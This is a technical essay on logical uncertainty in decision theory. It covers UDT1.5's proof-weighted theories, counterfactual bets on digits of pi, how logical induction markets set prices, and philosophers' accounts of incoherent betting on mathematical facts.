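A single program can handle both bets if its input describes the bet on offer. The program calculates in the straight bet and pays in the counterfactual one, the combination that the *Notes* set out to achieve. The calculation enters only through B, so the agent can use the result and still keep its weight on T-even.

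### When the short proofs win

T-even also proves that "calculate, then bet" loses. The proof carries out the calculation, shows that the program bets on odd, and then applies the axiom that the digit is even. For the 10^100th digit, this proof would be more than 10^80 bits long. Even if the proof for an earlier digit needed only a million bits, its weight would be about 2^−1,000,000, far too small to affect the average.

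Spurious proofs are a greater danger. If A does not run B, a theory can prove this by tracing A's search, and can then prove any claim about what would result from running B. The length of the search offers some protection. If A examines every string of up to 300 bits, it has about 10^90 candidates to check, so a proof that traces the search is vastly longer than any proof A examines. But a clever proof might avoid the trace, as the one in Eisenstat's counterexample does, and Slepnev gives no theorem that rules this out.

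Choosing programs does remove one bad argument from the previous section. There, an observer reasoned that if an agent that calculates the digit accepts a bet on "even", it must have calculated "even" and will win. In UDT1.5, the corresponding assumption is that A runs the program "accept". A chooses its program without calculating the digit, so this assumption gives no information about the digit.

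### Averaging before or after the proofs compete

The table averages the answers that the two theories give separately. Slepnev's formula, read literally, instead pools the proofs from all the theories before computing shares, so a theory with shorter proofs gets more influence than its weight alone would give it.

In the counterfactual bet, the proof in T-even has to cover the predictor's altered run of the program, so it may well be longer than the proof in T-odd. Suppose it is seven bits longer, about the length of one typed character, and each theory has one relevant proof. The odds on T-even then fall from 1:1 to 1:128, so paying is worth about −$22 and the agent refuses.

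A theory with an obvious contradiction would distort the agent's decision more. In PA plus 0 = 1, it takes only a few lines to prove that running B earns a million dollars. If that proof is 100 bits shorter than the legitimate proof in T-odd, it counts for about 10^30 times as much. Even with a weight of one in a billion, PA plus 0 = 1 would still determine the decision.

The fix is to compute shares within each theory first and then average them by weight. No theory can then have more influence than its weight, so a small weight on PA plus 0 = 1 does little harm as long as payoffs are bounded. That theory also gives nearly the same answers for every program, so they mostly cancel when programs are compared. The fix needs a rule for theories that prove nothing about what U returns, since their shares are undefined.

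### How the world program describes the predictor

The agent pays in the table because U overwrites the parity test. If the predictor instead runs the agent on the message that the digit is odd, UDT1.5 finds the loophole described earlier, which is a program that calculates the digit and pays only if the result contradicts the message. This program averages $5,000, more than always paying does. The real digit is odd, so the agent keeps its $100.

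The discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a different rule for the predictor, which compares the shortest proof of "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" with the shortest proof of "if the digit is odd, the agent refuses" and believes the statement with the shorter proof. This closes the loophole, because a short proof shows, supposing that the digit is odd, that the agent's calculation agrees with the message and that the agent refuses. The predictor then gives no prize, and the best program is again one that pays.

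One participant objected that the digit's value might have a very short proof. The predictor could then refute "the digit is odd" before learning anything about the agent, and would penalise the agent for something the agent couldn't control. The reply was that a logical coin may only make sense if its result is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the bet depended on whether 1 equals 1, even a causal decision theorist would see the answer in advance and never have committed to paying. Another commenter pointed out that proof lengths change when an agent adds known theorems to its axioms, so agents with different knowledge would disagree about which counterfactuals are natural.

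The rule also makes T-even harder to use. Proving in T-even what the predictor concludes requires showing that the other side has no shorter proof. Checking every candidate of up to 1,000 bits would involve about 10^301 cases, which is more work than calculating the digit. Without a shortcut, the contradiction in T-even would come first, and the proofs by explosion would no longer be the long ones.

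### Where the weights come from

Slepnev says that UDT1.5 solves the problem "given a suitable prior", but he does not construct one. The equal weights on T-even and T-odd are an assumption. Even if one half is obviously the right weight with a single digit, the list of theories quickly becomes unmanageable as digits are added. Designers who don't know the parities of 100 digits need a theory for each combination, or about 10^30.

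For other mathematical questions, the right weight is less obvious. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* asks how many rules of thumb an agent should use if the bet depends on whether a large number is prime. With the stakes of the counterfactual bet, the number of rules can determine whether the agent pays. Suppose the predictor rewards the agent if a particular number near 10^100 is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About 0.43% of numbers of that size are prime, which is below the break-even weight of 1%, so the agent should refuse. If the designers noticed that the number is odd, the figure rises to 0.87%, and the agent should still refuse. If they also noticed that it isn't divisible by 3, the figure rises to 1.3%, and the agent should pay.

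A general preference for simplicity will not give us the weights either. A universal inductor predicts a sequence by favouring continuations that short programs produce. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this predictor already favours the true digits of pi, because a short program prints all of them, while a sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs is more complex. A program that changed only the 10^100th digit would need extra instructions. If these took seven bits or more, the predictor would give "even" a weight of less than 1%.

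In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a "thin" logical prior and gives three requirements for it. An agent must be able to compute it more precisely without letting in new logical facts, it must represent the consequences of different policies, and it must let the agent use later calculations. Once UDT1.5 has its weights, it meets these requirements fairly well. Searching longer proofs barely changes its probabilities, because long proofs get so little weight, so T-even keeps its half of the weight. In Demski's approximation to his prior, by contrast, T-even loses its weight as the checks get longer. UDT1.5 also leaves later calculations to B.

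Benson-Tilsen accepts that a thin prior may contain some logical facts from the start. The agent will then refuse counterfactual bets on those facts, which does no harm because no earlier version of it would have wanted to pay. It is still unclear which facts the prior should contain, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that the choice may depend partly on human judgement.

### The cost of the search

A has to search over programs as well as proofs. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and for each one A has to find the short proofs about what happens if A runs it. On a finite machine, the list of programs is finite, so the search will end, but no real computer could complete it for an interesting problem.

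Slepnev asks only for a B that approximately maximizes utility, and B may itself be a program that continues the search. But UDT1.5 omits the second of Dai's changes, so it doesn't consider how long A takes to choose. Dai gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. In his variant, the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and expects it to leave the second box only if the simulation has announced that choice by then. The agent has 10^200 steps, but if A spends 10^150 of them on its search, it will lose the prize however good B is.

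Later proposals keep the two stages but replace the proofs with a logical inductor, an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical claims improve as it runs. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests spending a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then running it. The successor would calculate the digit in a straight bet and pay in the counterfactual one. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* develops this idea by using the inductor's probabilities from an early stage to choose the policy.

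It is hard to decide how early the agent should stop. If it stops too soon, its beliefs may be so poor that it picks a terrible program. If it waits too long, the inductor may have learned the digit, and the agent will refuse to pay. UDT1.5 does not face this trade-off in the same form, because its ignorance of the digit comes from its weights and more searching does not remove it, though someone has to choose those weights.

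### A replacement for the proof weights

Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* keeps UDT1.5's search for a program but uses a different prior. The new prior is meant to make the agent treat a theorem the same way whether it comes from the agent's own proof search or from another computer that the agent knows runs the same search.

Like his 2012 prior, the new one draws random sentences and rejects any that conflict with those already drawn. The test for conflict, which a computer can always complete, uses a logic that covers "and", "or", "not" and "PA proves that". This logic includes the rule that whatever PA proves is true, so an agent that learns that PA proves a sentence becomes certain of that sentence, however it learned this.

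T-even gets weight under this prior, since nothing in the test reveals the digit. However, the test does not enforce arithmetic, so a random collection of sentences may not connect the digit to the code that calculates it. Where that connection is missing, "calculate, then bet on the result" would win only about half the time. The agent would have to start with the theorem that the code is correct to have a good reason to calculate. UDT1.5 already has this theorem because T-even and T-odd both contain PA.

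The proposal also lacks a proof that the probabilities approach a coherent distribution as the agent learns more theorems. It does not lower a sentence's probability after a long, unsuccessful search for a proof, although it should.

The first commenter on the post, apparently Slepnev, is not too attached to the prior in UDT1.5 and is happy to see someone design a better one. The commenter also questions why the agent should learn that a sentence is provable instead of learning that it is true. The answer given is that an updateless agent does not automatically trust what its later self will prove. If its designers built in a rule for accepting each new theorem as true, the agent would want to remove the rule.

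### Dropping the worlds that clash

UDT1.5 lets an agent reason from a false supposition by giving weight to a theory in which the supposition is an axiom. An agent that is never fully certain of anything could reason from the supposition without such a theory, by dropping the possibilities that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose an agent is choosing between $5 and $10. It is 99% sure that it will take the larger amount and 99.99% sure that $10 is more than $5. It then supposes that it takes the $5. Exactly one of the two beliefs can be true in that case, so it rules out the possibilities that both are true or both are false. Of the remaining probability, about 99% goes to its having taken the smaller amount and about 1% to $5 being the larger amount, so it mostly gives up the belief it was less sure of. Once the agent stops supposing that it took the $5,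 it returns to its original beliefs.

This gives a sensible answer in a case where the shortest proof does not. Suppose an agent accepts even-money bets on "even" only when its calculation comes out even. It has calculated "odd" and is 99.99% sure of the result, but only 99% sure that it will act on it. If it supposes that it accepts anyway, it should be about 99% sure that it failed to follow its own rule and will lose. The short proof discussed earlier implies that it would win. Before the calculation, the same method correctly gives the opposite answer, because with even odds on the digit, acceptance would almost certainly mean that the calculation had come out even.

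However, the answer depends on whether the agent has more doubt about its own discipline or its arithmetic. If it trusted its discipline more, it would conclude that accepting meant the calculation was wrong. Some suppositions also contradict too much of mathematics for the agent to reason from them. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives the example of an algorithm that uses the singular-value decomposition of a matrix, a standard way of factoring it. Asking what the algorithm would return if no such decomposition existed makes no sense, because too much else about matrices would have to change.

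Dropping worlds also doesn't give the agent a reason to pay in the counterfactual bet. Once it has calculated the digit, it can imagine that the digit is even by keeping only the possibilities in which it made a mistake. But the total weight of those possibilities is far below the 1% that would justify paying. The agent would pay only if it used its weights from before the calculation, as UDT1.5 does.

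*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* formally defines a similar method. That method assigns true or false to every sentence by a fair coin toss, then keeps only the assignments that contain no contradiction of length D or less. While D is too small to settle the digit, "even" has a probability of about one half. To evaluate an action, the agent also discards every assignment in which it does not take that action, and uses the largest D at which some assignments remain. For an action the agent does not take, this D is just below the length at which contradictions rule the action out.

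In simple problems, this gives the right values, because the consequences of an action have much shorter proofs than the agent's choice. But in the counterfactual bet, whichever action the agent takes, the other scores higher. If the agent refuses, and its refusal is easier to prove than the digit, the method evaluates paying at a depth where the digit is still unknown, so paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0. If the agent pays, no contradiction ever rules out paying, so D can grow large enough for the method to prove that the digit is odd. Paying then scores −$100, and refusing still scores $0. Evaluating both actions at the same depth would remove the conflict, but someone would have to choose a depth that leaves the digit unknown.

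## Logical induction: prices set by a market of traders

A method that searches for contradictions up to a fixed depth needs someone to choose the depth. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, avoids this choice. It describes a reasoner that gives a sentence a probability before the sentence is proved or disproved, then revises that probability day by day as new theorems are proved. The reasoner treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives "the digit is even" a probability of one half will buy or sell that share for 50 cents.

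The theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A *world* is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language. It is *plausible* on a given day if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. The digit is odd, but it is even in some plausible worlds until the list contains enough of the calculation to exclude them.

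### How a trader beats the market

A *trader* is a program that places orders each day in response to the prices so far. Its running time on day n must be polynomial in n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At the end of each day, a trader has one total for each world that is plausible on that day: its cash plus the value its shares would have in that world. The trader *exploits* the market if these totals never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it, a requirement called the *logical induction criterion*.

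Suppose two programs for calculating pi always agree, but the only way to prove that they agree at position 10^n is to run both. Let s(n) be the sentence that they agree there, and suppose the market charges 80 cents for s(n) on day n. A trader buys one share, waits until the list includes that sentence, then buys a share in the current day's sentence, and so on. Each share is eventually worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader is never down by more than 80 cents, and after 1,000 shares it has gained $200. Its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

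The trader only has to write the sentences down, which is quick because 10^n has just n + 1 digits, and check the list now and then. It doesn't have to run the two programs or know why they agree. The market must raise its prices for later sentences before the list reaches them, or it will lose to the trader. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in general and call it *provability induction*. If a polynomial-time program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are.

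A trader can also profit from sentences that the list never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. The trader in the first example can't drop from buying a whole share to buying nothing as soon as the price passes 80 cents. It could instead reduce its order gradually, from a whole share at 80 cents to half a share at 85 and nothing from 90 upward. Without this rule, some markets would have no stable price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, no price would balance buying and selling. With continuous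 orders, some price does, and for a sequence of such sentences that price approaches 50 cents.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct sets prices by predicting what all the traders will do. Each day it takes four steps:

1. It runs the first n programs on a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scales down the copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
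3. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b). If any single trader could exploit the market, this combined trader could too.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day in any world.

The fourth step always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a rule raises the price of whatever the combined trader is buying and lowers the price of whatever it is selling, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The orders are continuous, so the rule is too, and the theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm looks for fractions close enough to these prices. The limits on the trader's daily gains, $1/2, $1/4, $1/8 and so on, never add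 up to more than $1, so the combined trader gains less than $1 in total, and no trader exploits the market.

The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. An adversary who chooses which theorems to reveal therefore can't make a price oscillate forever. The limiting prices form a coherent distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of PA, so T-even ends up with no weight.

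Before that limit, the prices of sentences about distant digits depend on what the traders can predict. Suppose half of the sentences "the digit of pi at position 10^n is even" are true, and no selection rule available to the traders picks out a subsequence with a different proportion. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. This gives the ignorant agent the probability it wants, although nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition.

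### What the prices imply about consistency

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about consistency. In each, the inductor runs on the theorems of a theory T, such as PA, that is consistent, has axioms that a machine can list, and can represent every computable function.

1. *Belief in finitistic consistency.* Let f be any computable function. The price on day n of "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1.
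2. *Belief in the consistency of a stronger theory.* The same is true for any other consistent theory whose axioms a machine can recognise, even one that proves T consistent. An inductor over PA will come to trust standard set theory in this way, if set theory is consistent.
3. *Disbelief in inconsistent theories.* Suppose a polynomial-time program names an inconsistent theory for each day, again with recognisable axioms. The price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1.

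All three follow from provability induction. A machine can check every proof up to a given length, so if none contains a contradiction, T proves that none does. If a theory is inconsistent, its contradiction has a finite proof that T can verify. In the first theorem, f can grow extremely fast, because we can describe the number f(n) in a sentence without calculating it.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the first two theorems aren't impressive alone. An algorithm could satisfy both by treating every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction, however long that takes. The third theorem rules this out, because it requires the market to put a low price on the nth theory's consistency by day n, for all large enough n. For example, let the nth theory be PA plus the claim that a certain program never stops, where each program does stop but takes enormously longer than the last.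 If the programs are easy to write down, the market will eventually put a low price on each new theory's consistency long before its program stops.

The three theorems concern limits. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but there is no computable bound on when that day comes. The theorems also give no similar guarantee for the unrestricted claim "PA is consistent". PA neither proves nor refutes this claim, so its price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

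The third theorem is less useful for T-even than its name suggests. A program could name T-even every day, and the price of "T-even is inconsistent" would approach $1, but perhaps only after someone had calculated the digit. To make the price rise earlier, we would need a sequence of similar theories, such as PA plus the wrong parity for the digit at position 10^n. Generating that sequence requires knowing which parity is wrong, and there is no known way to find out in time polynomial in n, so the theorem doesn't apply.

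If the program always adds the axiom "even" instead, about half of its theories are inconsistent. The nth theory is inconsistent if the digit is odd or if PA itself is inconsistent. The price of the claim that the nth theory is inconsistent therefore tends toward about one half plus half the price of "PA is inconsistent". If "PA is inconsistent" cost 10 cents, the claim would cost about 55 cents.

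### Running the market on T-even

An inductor over PA evaluates T-even from outside, but we could instead give the market T-even's own theorems. *Logical Induction* assumes a consistent theory when it derives the properties of inductors, but its existence theorem does not require consistency. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short presentation of the same framework, also states that a computable inductor exists for *any* deductive process.

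T-even proves both "even" and "odd", so its list must eventually contradict itself by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. Let N be the first day this happens. On each day before N, a trader holds shares in only finitely many sentences, so its holdings can have only finitely many values across the plausible worlds. From day N onward, no world makes the whole list true, so there are no plausible worlds in which to value the holdings, and later profits and losses don't count.

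Each trader's record therefore consists of finitely many values, so it has an upper limit, and no trader can exploit any market. This makes every computable sequence of prices a logical inductor over T-even, including one where the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 1 cent.

The criterion doesn't constrain prices even on the days before N, when there are still plausible worlds, because it forbids only unlimited gains, and a trader can't make unlimited gains in finitely many days. Every market therefore satisfies the criterion over T-even, which is analogous to explosion in logic, where T-even proves every sentence.

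Day N can also come much earlier than you would expect from the length of the shortest contradiction. If the list for day n contains every theorem with a proof of up to n characters, it will include each step of the digit's calculation long before n is large enough for one proof to contain them all, and together these steps contradict the axiom that the digit is even. But compiling such a list would take more work than the calculation itself, so a single day may last longer than the age of the universe. A slower process that adds theorems as a real computer finds them would not reach the contradiction for the 10^100th digit.

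The algorithm does more than the criterion requires. Its prices on any day depend only on the lists up to that day. If nothing were added to T-even's list after day N − 1, just before the contradiction appears, the sentences on it would still have a plausible world. Running the algorithm on that list would therefore produce a logical inductor, and its prices through day N − 1 would be the same as the algorithm's prices for T-even. Those prices may be sensible, but the theorems about limits guarantee nothing about them.

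The algorithm as written breaks down on day N because no plausible worlds are left. To keep a trader within its budget, it scales the trader's orders by the smallest factor that any plausible world requires. A programmer could add a rule for this case. If the rule sets the factor to 0, nobody trades and every price falls to zero. If it sets the factor to 1, budgets no longer limit trading. The final step would still find prices, because it considers all worlds, plausible or not, but those prices would have no connection to the theorems.

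A different design replaces the theorem prover and its list of theorems with a finite set of programs that have infinite money. Hobson (2023) asked about this design in *What happens with logical induction when*. Mark Xu answered that it more or less works, though continuity would require an infinite family of programs or budgets that grow without limit. He guessed that if the axioms were inconsistent, trading would not stop at any price. In T-even, one program would keep buying "even" below $1 while another kept selling it above $0. Traders with limited funds can balance each other at a price in between, but programs with infinite money would both keep trading.

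### An early day as a logical prior

An inductor over PA doesn't have this problem, because PA is consistent, and the inductor can still give T-even weight for a time. Its prices on an early day could therefore serve as a logical prior. If "even" costs 50 cents that day, an agent that uses those prices values paying in the counterfactual bet at $4,950. In UDT1.5, the designers must choose the weights on the theories, but here the market sets them.

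Market prices may also be better weights. In the bet on a tower of five 2s, Demski's 2012 prior can fail to reflect that odd first digits are more common. In a market, a trader can bet on the first digits of many similar numbers. If 60.89% of those digits are odd and the traders can't predict which, the price of a bet on odd approaches 60.89 cents.

However, the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. So if we set every price on day 23 to zero, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor. If the agent took its prior from that day, it would give "even" no weight and refuse to pay.

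Any guarantee about early prices must therefore come from the algorithm, but its early prices depend on arbitrary choices. On day 10, only the first ten programs on its list are trading, and earlier programs have more influence than later ones, so numbering the programs differently could change the prices. The algorithm also gives a price of zero to every sentence that its combined trader isn't trading. If none of the first ten programs trades on sentences about the 10^100th digit, "even" and "odd" both have a price of zero on day 10.

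In the counterfactual bet, the agent should pay whenever the price for "even" is above about 1 cent, provided the prices for the two parities add up to $1, so even a large error in that price can leave the decision unchanged. The other requirements are stricter. By the chosen day, the prices must reflect how the predictor works and what each policy would earn, without yet reflecting the digit's parity, but they may come to reflect the parity first.

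An early inductor also does not generally distrust its later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, in the limit, today's price for a sentence equals the price the market expects it to have on a given later day. A price of 50 cents for "even" is compatible with knowing that the price will later be close to either $0 or $1. If the market learns only that the later price will be above 95 cents, its present price should be at least about 95 cents.

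This doesn't give whoever writes a successor a reason to prefer one that refuses to pay. They can fully trust the successor's calculation of the digit and still want it to pay when the digit is odd, because the $10,000 depends on the policy in both cases.

However, an agent that kept betting at its early prices would lose to traders who kept learning. If it still charged 50 cents for "odd" after the calculation, anyone could buy a share each day for a sure profit. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that even the coherent limiting prices fail if an agent uses them unchanged from the first day.

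We can see why by imagining a trader that can read those prices exactly. The trader uses new true-or-false symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on that PA leaves completely open. It builds a longer and longer conjunction, adding either the next symbol or its negation, whichever makes the conjunction cheaper. Each addition at least halves the price, so the trader can buy one share of every conjunction for at most $1 in total. There is always a plausible world in which all of them are true, and the value of the trader's shares there grows without limit. A real inductor avoids this by raising its prices as the trader buys.

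According to the post, this suggests that the criterion may be too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as the limit itself. An updateless agent can use fixed early prices to choose a policy, but that policy should let the agent calculate before it accepts an ordinary bet.

### Prices that suppose a falsehood

To choose a policy, the agent also has to work out what would happen if the digit were even. The usual formula for the probability of φ supposing ψ is

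P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ).

Suppose "even" costs 50 cents and "even, and the predictor pays $10,000" costs 45 cents. Dividing 45 by 50 gives a 90% probability that the predictor pays if the digit is even. The agent can calculate this without reasoning in T-even.

The formula needs adjusting because an early market may price "φ and ψ" higher than ψ alone. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, so the ratio is 12. They cap the result at 1, and also set it to 1 whenever the price of ψ is zero.

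They then prove that supposing ψ throughout turns an inductor over a theory into an inductor over that theory plus ψ. The result is useful if ψ is consistent with the theory. For example, supposing more of PA's axioms each day turns an inductor over no axioms into one over PA. If we instead start with PA and suppose that the digit is even, we get an inductor over T-even. But every market is an inductor over T-even, so the theorem is true but uninformative in this case.

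The ratios also become unreliable. Once the list refutes "even", both shares in the formula are worthless in every plausible world, and traders will sell them until their prices are close to zero. If "even" has fallen to a tenth of a cent, the other share might cost 90% of that or 10%, and that percentage would be the probability that the predictor pays. A trader can profit by selling either share, but it can't make a sure profit from the ratio being wrong. The theorem that prices converge doesn't guarantee that the ratio converges, because both prices approach zero.

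If the price of "even" reaches exactly zero, the rule gives every sentence a conditional probability of 1. An agent that supposed the digit was even would then have the same problem as the naive bettor, because it would be certain both that it received $10,000 and that it received nothing.

When asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, mathematicians can answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, rather than that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to such questions among the things a good reasoner should provide, and call their algorithm's performance on this point "interesting but unclear".

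### Choosing actions with a market

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to address a limitation of agents that cooperate by proof. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a set budget that its opponent will cooperate, but it can't use strong evidence that falls short of a proof. A logical inductor could instead put a price on "my opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

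The predictor in the counterfactual bet could do the same, using the conditional price of "the agent pays" given that the digit is odd. Classical logic reads "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" as "either the digit is even or the agent pays", but the predictor shouldn't use the price of that sentence. While "even" costs 50 cents, the sentence should cost at least 50 cents too, even if the agent is sure to refuse. The conditional price doesn't have this fault. It works best before anyone has calculated the digit, when neither parity has a price near zero.

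An agent that uses these prices must also decide how long to think and about what, and the inductor doesn't help with either. It can't concentrate on the one digit that matters for a decision, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They compare the inductor to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which has guided practical methods.

Actions that the agent doesn't take pose a further difficulty. Suppose an agent faces a bet every day and always refuses, and the list records each refusal by the next day. A trader that sells one share in "the agent pays" each day never risks more than $1, so the criterion requires the total price of these shares to be finite. Suppose another trader buys a share each day in "the agent pays and something terrible happens". If each share costs no more than that day's share in "the agent pays", this trader's total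 losses are also finite, and it may never go broke.

If the list has already ruled out the terrible outcome, other traders can sell that share in any quantity without risk. They will push its price down much faster than the price of "the agent pays", and the conditional price will be right. But if the outcome is still open when the agent decides, each share sold could cost the seller $1. A trader with limited funds can then sell only a limited number at a time, and its total gains are finite, so the criterion allows the error to persist. The agent may then go on refusing because of a false belief that it never tests.

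The agent could test the belief by paying on a small share of days that the traders can't predict. The prices of "the agent pays" would then sum to infinity, and traders who were wrong about the consequences would keep losing money. In the counterfactual bet, though, these tests would mislead the agent. The digit is odd, so the agent would lose $100 every time it paid and never observe the $10,000, which the predictor awards only if the digit is even.

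## Agents who miss logical implications

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective probability theory, raised the problem of betting on digits of pi in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), long before anyone designed a market of traders to price such bets. His theory required a person who had to risk money on a remote digit to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that doing so would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

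Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019) traces the requirement to a game Bruno de Finetti devised. A bookie names a price for each quantity, and a gambler decides how much of it to buy or sell at that price. The bookie is incoherent if the gambler can find a finite set of trades that makes money in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that a bookie is coherent exactly when all the prices are expected values under one probability distribution. The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2 in every state, so a bookie who prices it at anything else is sure to lose.

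An agent that charges 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if the 10^100th digit is even has the same problem. The digit is odd in every state, so the standard state space cannot represent the agent's doubt. Some philosophers have responded by changing the state space.

### Making room for ignorance

Ian Hacking (1967) lets the agent determine its own space of possibilities. An implication constrains the agent's probabilities only once the agent has proved it. T-even therefore remains possible until the agent refutes it, while the agent rules out PA plus 0 = 1 almost at once.

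Daniel Garber (1983) keeps the rules for "and", "or" and "not" but ignores the internal structure of the statements they connect. He treats "the digit is odd" as a single unit, like a letter in a formula, and does the same with each axiom of PA. The agent can give "the digit is odd" any probability, but, as under Eisenstat's prior, it must be certain of every statement that is true by the rules for those three words alone. "0 = 1" is also a single unit, so these rules do not distinguish T-even from PA plus 0 = 1.

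Haim Gaifman (2004) restricts the rules of inference that the probabilities must respect. Two equivalent statements can then have different probabilities if the permitted steps are not enough to prove them equivalent. If the rules cover arguments of a few lines but not a calculation of 10^80 steps, the agent will reject 0 = 1 and remain unsure of the digit. This is close to what the designers of a logical prior want, though someone has to choose the permitted steps.

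Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the remaining rules are still too strict to describe real ignorance. Someone may have looked up a distant digit of pi and still fail to recognise a truth of propositional logic with forty letters. Hacking's account avoids this objection, but they question how much of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices it preserves. An agent that hadn't noticed that "even" and "odd" exclude each other could charge 90 cents for a bet on each and still count as coherent in its own space.

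An agent can also be coherently unsure of a digit of pi if it doesn't know that the question is about pi. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a "Stooge" who sees all the data and reports only what the statistician has asked to hear. In an example by Seidenfeld and colleagues, the Stooge draws random points in a circle and reports how many fall in a region, without revealing that the region is an inscribed square. The true hit rate is 2/π. The statistician starts with a uniform distribution over hit rates, and after 10^16 draws is more than 99.9% sure that the rate is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge, who knows about the square, can then report that the statistician is at least 99.9% sure that pi's sixth decimal digit is 2.

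The statistician's probabilities are all coherent, but only because the Stooge withholds a relevant fact. Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that a statistician could say in general which facts to withhold. The method would also be useless for the 10^100th digit, because the sampling would take far longer than calculating the digit.

### How fast a bookmaker could profit

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to keep the standard space and accept that an agent with doubts about the digit is incoherent. The degree of incoherence matters. Rounding probabilities to either ten decimal places or two can make them incoherent, but rounding to two gives a gambler much more to exploit.

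The size of the gambler's profit is not a good measure, because the gambler can double it by doubling every trade. They therefore divide it by an *escrow*, an amount that grows in proportion to the trades:

rate of incoherence = guaranteed gain / escrow

The escrow can represent the bookie's greatest possible loss, the gambler's greatest possible loss, or the size of the stakes.

Suppose the agent offers to trade $1 shares in "even" at 50 cents. A gambler who knows that the digit is odd sells it one share and keeps the 50 cents. The rate is 0.5 if the escrow is the $1 stake, but 1 if the escrow is the agent's greatest possible loss, because the agent loses the same 50 cents in every state. If the agent lowers its price to 1 cent, the rate based on the stake falls to 0.01. The rate based on the agent's loss stays at 1 for any price above zero and is undefined at zero. The gambler's greatest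 possible loss can't serve as the escrow either, because the gambler can't lose. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the stake as the escrow for mistakes about mathematics, so the rate for a single price is its distance from the true value.

A gambler can sometimes guarantee a profit without knowing the digit. Suppose the agent prices n outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and the prices add up to q. If q > 1, the gambler sells the agent one share in each outcome. When the escrow is the sum of the agent's greatest possible losses on each bet, the rate is (q − 1)/q. If the prices instead add up to r < 1, the gambler buys one share in each outcome, and the rate is (1 − r)/(n − r).

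These formulas quantify two earlier failures. In PA plus 0 = 1, weighing proofs by length gave each of the ten possible values of the digit a probability of about 8/9. Used as prices, these probabilities add up to about 8.9, so the rate is about 89%. An early logical inductor might price both "even" and "odd" at zero, which gives a rate of 1/2. Prices of 50 cents for each parity add up to $1, so only a gambler who has calculated the digit can exploit them.

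The measure can also guide the agent when it has to price a new bet. Let X be a bet whose lowest payoff is x₁ and highest is xₙ, and let μ be the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the agent's price for that outcome. If q is above 1, the agent's rate of loss does not increase as long as its price p(X) satisfies

max(x₁, μ − (q − 1)xₙ) ≤ p(X) ≤ min(xₙ, μ − (q − 1)x₁).

Suppose an agent that hasn't calculated the digit prices shares in each parity at 60 cents, so q is 1.2 and the rate is 1/6. It is then offered the ordinary bet, which wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. Here μ is 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 100 = $5,940, and the formula allows any price from $3,940 to $5,960. At $5,960, a gambler could sell the agent this bet along with 10,100 shares in "odd" and make $2,020 whatever the digit is. The agent's greatest possible losses on the two trades add up to $12,120,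 so the rate is still exactly 1/6, but any higher price would increase it.

The whole range is above zero, so the agent should accept the bet if it can't calculate the digit first. If its prices for the two parities had added up to $1, the only safe price would have been μ. With each parity priced at 50 cents, μ would be $4,950, the ordinary expected value.

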